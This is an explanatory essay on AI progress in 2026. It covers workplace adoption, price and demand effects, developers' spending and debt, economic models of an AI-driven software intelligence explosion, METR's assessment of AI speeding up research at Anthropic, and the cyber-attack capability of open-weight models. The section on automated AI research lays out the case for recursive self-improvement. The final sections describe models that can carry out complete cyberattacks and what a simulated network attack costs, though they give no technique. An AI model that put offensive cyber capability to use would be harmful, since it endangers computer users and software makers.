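Many workers use AI, but few use it every day. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees found that the share who use AI in their jobs rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in February 2026, but only 13% used it daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). Another study that Gallup took part in found that 54% hadn't used it at work at all (Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026). In both, about 28% used it weekly. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption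 "widespread but shallow" because AI has reached many occupations and tasks, but fewer than half of the workers in most of them.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. Among people who do each task, the share using AI ranged from 25% for keeping records to 57% for designing software. Even in software, only 10% said AI did all or nearly all of the work. About one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before. Yet 20% of workers said AI now does something they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

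The benefits are concentrated too. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly. The 9% who say it saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved.

This helps explain how revenue can grow severalfold while most workers barely use the product. A small group of heavy users, many of them programmers, can pay for a great deal of computing power, so slow adoption elsewhere has done little to delay better models. It has probably limited how many workplaces depend on them, but the rise in near-daily use suggests that this protection is weakening.

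### What falling prices do

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but the rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder set.

Falling prices can support both sides. A developer that charges a high price this year can expect rivals to offer the same ability for a fraction of that price next year, which reduces its profits. But lower prices bring in customers who couldn't afford AI before and make it worthwhile to run agents for hours on tasks that nobody would have paid for at the old prices.

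Which effect wins depends on how strongly customers respond. Suppose that when the price falls by a factor of *p*, use grows by a factor of *p*^*e*, where *e* is what economists call the price elasticity of demand. Total spending then changes by a factor of

*p*^(*e* − 1)

If the price falls 13-fold and the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is 1.5, spending grows 3.6-fold. If *e* is 0.5, use grows 3.6-fold but spending falls by 72%. In a saturated market *e* is below 1, because customers who already have enough AI don't buy much more of it when it gets cheaper.

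Spending has risen so far. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs were plummeting but use was growing faster. It describes this as a Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Falling prices alone therefore aren't a sign of saturation. The rise in spending doesn't prove that *e* is above 1, though, since models also improved and some customers would have bought more at the old price.

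### Whether spending exceeds returns

Epoch AI's figures are strong evidence that companies are spending more than they will earn, although Epoch AI doesn't predict a crash. *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, while You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI industry's annualised revenue was about $175 billion in June.

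The two figures aren't directly comparable, because equipment lasts for years and some of it runs advertising and recommendation systems. If equipment lasts five years, each trillion dollars of it has to earn $200 billion a year to cover its cost, before electricity and staff. After five years of spending $1 trillion a year, the equipment in use would have to earn $1 trillion a year.

The developers have also taken on large obligations. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, more than its annualised revenue of just over $40 billion in August. The trade blog SaaStr, in *Anthropic just passed OpenAI in revenue*, says OpenAI projects a loss of $85 billion in 2028 and doesn't expect to break even until after 2030.

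Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About half of that, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030. That averages roughly $108 billion a year, more than its present annual revenue. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that this spending has risen from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion a quarter. If it keeps growing fourfold a year and revenue grows only 2.4-fold, it will exceed revenue in about 13 months.

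The best reply is that lenders have looked at these risks and lent anyway. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the lenders are partly protected because Broadcom and Google, suppliers that profit from the programme, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stop. But investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Anthropic's revenue has since grown about ninefold, so lending without the guarantee looks like a good decision so far.

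That reply shows only that money is available today. Investors also lend freely in bubbles, so AI may still not earn enough to repay them. Because of the guarantees, a developer's failure would also hurt its suppliers, which might then be less willing to support the next project.

Neither investors nor chip buyers have pulled back yet. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centres. Long contracts would delay any fall in spending, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power even if its customers' spending stops growing.

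A crash would also leave the existing chips in place. Lenders hold them as collateral and could sell or lease them to another developer, perhaps cheaply. Models would probably keep improving for a while.

### Evidence that would settle it

The case that saturated demand limits AI investment and deployment rests on argument rather than direct evidence. Growth at Anthropic has slowed, but nobody has shown that customers are running out of uses for AI, and investment and chip sales are still rising. Better models could also undo saturation by giving people something new to buy.

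The evidence partly supports slow adoption as a check on AI risk. Surveys show that adoption is slow, but nobody has measured how much harm this prevents. Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse or against accidents inside AI companies.

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is the figure to watch for saturation. In a maturing industry, You and Bye expect annual growth to drop from threefold to twofold, then to 50% and eventually to 20–30%. A combined total below about $210 billion in August 2027 would mean that revenue had failed to double since August 2026.

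If revenue missed the $210 billion mark, the price of renting a chip would show whether the cause was weak demand or a shortage of chips. Todd reports that rental prices fell by about 30% a year before the sharp rise in early 2026. Rising prices would mean that developers were still short of chips. If prices fell faster than 30% a year, developers would have chips to spare, and saturation would be the likely explanation.

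## Automated AI research against scarce compute and harder problems

A developer that can't afford more chips can still improve its models by finding better algorithms, and AI now does some of that research. If the improved models then speed up the search for even better algorithms, progress would accelerate without more chips, in what is called a software intelligence explosion. Limits on data, power and money would matter much less, because progress would no longer depend on getting more of them.

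But research has its own limits. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, they find the easy ideas first, and only so many people or AI agents can work usefully on a problem at once. Economists have tried to work out whether these limits would stop an explosion, and some evidence from inside one company has been available since November 2026.

### The feedback loop

A company might have an AI that can do everything a human AI researcher does, and enough chips to run 1,000 copies of it. If the copies discover an algorithm that does the same work with half the computation, the company can run 2,000 copies on the same chips, and the larger team can look for the next improvement. Better algorithms may also make each copy smarter or faster, which a company can't do for its human staff.

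Whitfill and Wu (2025) mention a small early example of automated AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, found better algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. A 1% saving won't set off an intelligence explosion. Larger savings might, but only if they come fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding more.

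Suppose the first doubling of algorithm quality takes the automated researchers a year, and each doubling lets the company run twice as many copies of them. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Mathematically, an endless series of doublings would fit into four years, though real algorithms would reach some physical limit first. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

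Whitfill and Wu write this race as

rate of improvement in *A* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is the research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes how the search changes as algorithms improve. If it is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, is a discount for researchers who get in each other's way. If effort grows in step with *A*, progress explodes when *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. With *λ* at 1, the fast case above has a *φ* of about 0.4 and the slow case about −0.6.

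Nobody knows the real sum. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier research that found, on imperfect and mixed evidence, that it could be above 1. There is less doubt that ideas get harder to find. According to Cotra, AI companies used to keep the rate of progress roughly constant only by increasing their staff and computing power exponentially.

### What more researchers can do with the same chips

The example has so far left out experiments. Most ideas for improving a model fail, and researchers usually have to train a model to find out which ones. So a thousand new colleagues are less useful if they all have to wait for the same chips.

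Economists describe such situations with a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), originally a formula for how much an economy makes from its workers and machines. Applied to AI research, it is

*Y* = [*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1 ÷ *ρ*)

- *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, with today's pace as 1.
- *K* is the computing power available for research, again with today's amount as 1.
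- *L* is the amount of research labour, human and artificial, on the same scale.
- *α* is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1.
- *ρ* describes how easily one input can replace the other. A negative value means that each needs the other.

The elasticity of substitution itself, written *σ*, equals 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*).

This example uses equal weights, so that *α* is 0.5, and keeps *K* at 1. If *ρ* is −0.4, the term *L*^(−0.4) shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and *Y* approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. An unlimited supply of researchers, however brilliant, could then make software progress at most 5.7 times as fast as today. If *ρ* is 0, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas function, and *Y* is the square root of *L*. Ten times the labour then gives about 3.2 times the progress, and there is no ceiling.

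| Research labour | Pace if *ρ* = −0.4 | Pace if *ρ* = −0.2 | Pace if *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The three versions barely differ at ten times the labour, so a company whose researchers had become ten times as productive could not tell from its own progress whether it faced a ceiling of 5.7 or no ceiling.

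Near a ceiling, extra researchers no longer add to the research effort, but each improvement still takes more effort than the one before because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress therefore slows again unless the company gets more chips.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* for AI research from how companies reacted to prices. They collected figures on wages, headcounts and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, one per company per year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so if the two can replace each other, companies should have moved heavily towards compute.

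When researchers became 1% more expensive relative to compute, the amount of compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. An elasticity above 1 means that labour can substitute for compute, so an intelligence explosion is possible if *φ* + *λ* is large enough.

The second version differs only in assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu measure the supply of these experiments as research compute divided by training compute. Models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do with things they can't replace. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, which economic theory doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without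 extra experiments, and an intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set one off.

The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer. The exercise does identify the disagreement, which is over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The less those lessons carry over to large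 models, the more compute limits research.

### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

Tom Davidson, who thinks an explosion is plausible, addresses the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI's example of a bottleneck strong enough to end an explosion early used a *ρ* of −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. Other economic estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

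Davidson doubts that estimates from factories tell us much about AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers could become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

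Estimated bottlenecks also tend to be weaker over longer periods, probably because firms need time to reorganise around the input that has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI might reorganise its own research in days or weeks. It could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the hopeless ones early. There are also many routes to better algorithms, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

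Davidson's most interesting argument is that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because a company can run twice as many on the same chips when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient. A sceptic can answer, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer of these than it could ten years ago, since the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such large experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

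This is better evidence than anything from factories because it is about AI, but it isn't decisive. Companies were hiring quickly in the same years and might have made even faster progress with more large experiments. Davidson's other main argument is that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given all the things abundant researchers could do. That is a judgment informed by conversations with people in the field, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

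He estimates a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, which means compute would hardly matter at first but could matter a great deal later. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10–40%. So although he defends the idea, he thinks an explosion of that size is less likely than not.

### Too many researchers at once

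Adding researchers can fail to speed up research even if there are enough chips for all of them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, distinguishes making things from discovering them. A second identical factory doubles the number of cars produced, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results.

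Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". The useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. Anthropic's agent teams are an example, because they let one project use more computing power productively at once. The *λ* in Whitfill and Wu's formula makes each extra researcher less useful but never useless, so enough researchers can still produce any speed of progress. Trammell thinks that is implausible, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

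Automated research is limited partly because some steps have to wait for others. If a project needs three experiments that each take a month, and each depends on the result of the one before, it takes three months with ten researchers or ten million. More chips allow more such projects to run at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one.

Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other. This should be easier for AI, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

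What happens to the feedback loop depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research effort grows, the limit never matters and the usual models are right.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens and takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

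The usual evidence that automating AI research would lead to an explosion comes from estimates that algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown. Trammell argues that these estimates are no longer enough, because they come from a time when researchers were scarce and the limit on teamwork rarely mattered. He doesn't claim that this limit, which hardly anyone has studied, will prevent or even delay an explosion.

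Another argument makes all these limits look weaker. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the chips stay fixed. In their economic model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere produced, within six years, a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite in the equations.

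Bottlenecks don't change that result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is a lot to assume, and people who expect slow adoption would dispute it, because the economic loop runs through the factories, laboratories and power companies that they expect to change over decades. Trammell says that economists' models have so far left out the limit on parallel work. If this model does too, six years is probably too short.

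### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to a measurement of the loop in operation. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. The team also held about 15 interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

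The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw the unreleased models' scores but did not ask to try the models. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased and released models on the same timeline.

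METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates how uncertain the figure is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to combine the benchmarks. When METR varied its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

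When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was a single jump with the release of Mythos and that the pace is otherwise unchanged. However, the unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend more likely.

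Based on all this and on evidence that it could not publish, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which are tasks whose results a computer or another model can grade. METR said that a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Even 1.3 would be at the top of the range that some close observers had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

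METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Things other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guesses that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If progress is twice as fast, AI alone would account for a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times. Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus on AI's share.

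The most important finding on the limits to research is that METR saw no bottleneck in computing power or data holding Anthropic back, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes the finding more narrowly, as no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. One researcher's account suggests why. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and with AI they now try far more of them. Those experiments were evidently limited by researchers' time, because if chips had been the constraint, faster programming would only have left more experiments waiting to run.

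AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". So most of the speed-up comes from people working with AI, and the loop in which AI replaces the researchers has hardly begun.

### The evidence METR could not show

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says the removed material included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts are among the missing material. METR could say only where it relied on this material.

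Anthropic said it redacted the details because they might help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since a company worried about a race should keep ways of speeding up AI research to itself. But the redactions also leave the evidence on the compute limit with a company whose value depends on whether that limit holds.

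Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

A company's public and private estimates can differ, as an earlier episode shows. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, while the private version allowed that it might well be more. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

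### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

For models to improve twice as fast, the researchers building them must speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra measures capability by effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines growth in effective compute as the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up an older model's training, using the old algorithms, to match the new model. Effective compute therefore grows when developers use more training compute or better algorithms.

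Suppose training compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two units out of three, doubling the total to six means they have to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

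To estimate how much labour faster algorithmic progress requires, Cotra uses the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, in which progress grows as the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, it would take perhaps 10 times as much labour, but stresses that the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

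Cotra pictures ten times the labour as researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the building. This differs from having ten times the staff, who would get in each other's way. On this account, Anthropic probably could not have matched the acceleration by hiring any number of people.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same steps give about 3 times the labour before any allowance for harder ideas. With doubled progress but *ρ* at −0.4, they give 5 to 22 times. The tenfold figure therefore isn't evidence of how strong the compute limit is, because the calculation assumes a strength for it. Testing that assumption requires a measurement of labour that doesn't rely on the formula.

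### Measuring how much AI helps

In the best-known attempt to measure how AI affects programmers' speed, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source programmers to use AI on tasks from their own projects between February and June 2025. The programmers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result, which many people still cite, describes tools that are long out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) studied 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks from August 2025 onwards. The ten programmers who had taken part before now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, though neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

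The true gains were probably larger, because the experiment was losing participants and tasks. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. A trial would have found the largest effect on such tasks. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much AI helped and began looking for other methods, including a survey it ran that spring (METR, 2026).

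Another method is to count code. Anthropic had announced that its contributors were adding 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the effect on research as a whole (Kwa 2026). He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. Their total output would then rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, by the Cobb–Douglas formula.

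The estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 whether or not coding can replace the other half of the job. If it can't, researchers will have moved hours from coding to the rest of their work, so they must be coding at least 20 times as fast to produce 8 times the code. If it can, they now spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. Other work can't be a strict bottleneck on coding, because the amount of code could then never have more than doubled.

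The code figure is the weakest part of the estimate because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Reducing the figure by a plausible amount to correct for this lowers the estimate to about 2. Staff may also be writing programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. At METR, for example, people have redone a project's entire statistical method just for a single sanity check. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

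| Estimate | Period | How much AI speeds up the work |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI*, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic | Early 2026 | 1.4, rising to 1.6 |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff | March 2026 | 4 |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code output | April to June 2026 | About 2.5 |
| Informal polls of Anthropic's staff | October 2026 | 12 |
| Cotra, inferred from METR's assessment | October 2026 | About 10 |

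The lowest figures come from *My picture of the present in AI*, which covers only research engineering. The highest come from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. People misjudged their own speed in 2025, and an employee who feels 12 times as productive may still spend hours waiting for a training run. Some of the spread is real, because AI has improved since the spring, but nobody can say how much. A range that reflects this uncertainty would put the labour uplift at Anthropic in October between about 3 and more than 10.

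### How well the limits are holding

None of the three limits has prevented AI research from accelerating. At Anthropic, progress sped up even though training compute did not grow any faster, as we would expect in the early stages of the feedback loop.

Scarce compute and harder problems have probably made the acceleration smaller. If researchers get ten times as much done but models improve only twice as fast, most of the extra work isn't speeding up progress. Part of the gap exists because training compute has grown no faster than before, and part may come from staff exaggerating how much more they get done. The rest would have to come from waiting for experiments, ideas getting harder to find, or duplicated effort. Nobody can say how large the rest is, because labour uplift is known only to within a factor of three or four.

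The evidence that scarce compute limits automated research is therefore partial. Researchers do need experiments, but nobody has measured how much this affects the pace of automated research, and the one evaluator with access to the data saw no sign that compute was a bottleneck. This limit also weakens over time, because companies keep adding chips and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. The evidence that ideas get harder to find is also partial. This limit is the most durable of the three, because faster progress only uses up the easy ideas sooner. The limit on parallel work may become the most important once companies run millions of AI researchers, but at present it is supported only by argument, and AI can help build the tools that raise it.

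Even a firm ceiling on software progress would allow AI to improve much faster than before. If software progress could never exceed 5.7 times its old pace, and algorithms used to account for half of all progress, models would improve at most 3.3 times as fast as before. Ten years of progress would then take three. Legislators and safety researchers would have less than a third of the time they would otherwise have had, even though this would not be an explosion.

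### An experiment with growing teams

Trammell proposes a way to measure how many AI researchers can usefully work together. Experimenters would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. Every group would start from the same code, so differences between groups would reflect their size rather than the growing difficulty of the problem. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat what others had done. The experimenters would then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and measure how much that size changed.

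The same set-up could test the compute limit. Under the CES formula, going from 10 to 1,000 times the labour on the same chips doubles the pace if *ρ* is −0.4 and multiplies it by ten if *ρ* is 0. No measurement at today's level of automation separates the two values so clearly. A group that stopped improving might be short of chips or poorly coordinated, so the experimenters would also have to give it more chips. If progress then picked up again, they could conclude that compute had been the limit.

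NanoGPT is tiny, however, and the main dispute is whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones. The remaining evidence has to come from the companies, and Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index offers one test. A *ρ* of −0.4 caps overall progress at about 3.3 to 4.1 times the old rate, depending on how much of past progress came from algorithms. If Anthropic's models began to improve five times as fast while its computing power kept growing at its old pace, that would rule out a compute limit of this strength. If the pace levelled off at two or three times the old rate while AI took over more of the research, that would match the limits the sceptics expect.

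## Cheaper cyberattacks against defensive use of AI

As models get better at programming, they also get better at finding security flaws, which criminals can use to break into computers and software makers can repair. AI raises risk by making break-ins cheaper, and the main opposing force is defenders' use of the same models, which Buterin wants to speed up. Attacks that AI agents start on their own are a separate problem.

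A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users, but a developer has none of these controls over an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A new attack skill therefore reaches anyone who wants it in roughly the time the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

### What an attack costs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

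The test included 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

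AISI also built simulated company networks, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks. The networks are also easier to attack than a well-guarded company's, since nobody is watching for intruders.

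Together the tests put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. The table pairs each one with a closed model of similar skill:

| Model | One run on a simulated network | One task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
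| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

An attacker could pay for about 70 network runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. More attempts help when success depends on luck, but not if the model can't do one of the steps at all. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older closed model that was never among the best at hacking. The prices also leave out the rest of an attacker's work, such as choosing a victim and turning stolen access into money.

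### Why Epoch AI's figure is higher

Epoch AI's October estimate looks less alarming. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covers only cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores 160 on this index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

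Much of the difference comes from how each group measures the lag. AISI counts from the release of a closed model to the release of an open one that matches it. Epoch AI counts back from the day of its estimate, in mid-October, although GLM-5.3 came out in August. GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind by AISI's method. Epoch AI's figure also grows by a day for every day without a better open model, while AISI's stays the same.

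The two groups also tested different models. AISI set its own tasks, while Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks and warns that some scores rest on only a few. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that the gap has widened since July.

AISI had cautioned that its result could not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in April. GLM-5.3 has repeated only part of it. Closed models rose from 157 in March to 165 in April, when Claude Mythos Preview came out, while GLM-5.3 scored 160. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Hacking skill seems to spread about as fast as other AI skills, because in May Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the general lag at four months.

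### A head start of about four months

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a new skill, their developers can share it with defenders and withhold it from everyone else. Defenders have to do more in that time than find flaws. Suppose they take one month to find a flaw, one to confirm it, two to write a fix and two to get it onto customers' computers. The total is six months, so if the lag is five months, the last customers are exposed for one month. A model that found flaws instantly would remove that month of exposure, but a company that takes half a year to install updates would still be exposed.

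Anthropic tried to use such a head start with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and gave it only to organisations it trusted to protect important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, when Anthropic began admitting more partners. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

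That head start is largely over. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) find that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks by itself. Newer closed models give defenders another head start, but only if defenders get them before the public does. The evidence partly supports early access as a defence. The partners found flaws, but nobody has compared them with similar organisations that had to wait, so the number of attacks they avoided is unknown.

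### More flaws found than fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of a defender that turned discoveries into repairs. It fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mythos Preview helped with 271 of the flaws fixed in a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those highly severe. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a system for finding flaws was "necessary but not sufficient". Mozilla's engineers also had to connect it to the rest of their process for handling flaws, such as checking whether somebody had already reported them.

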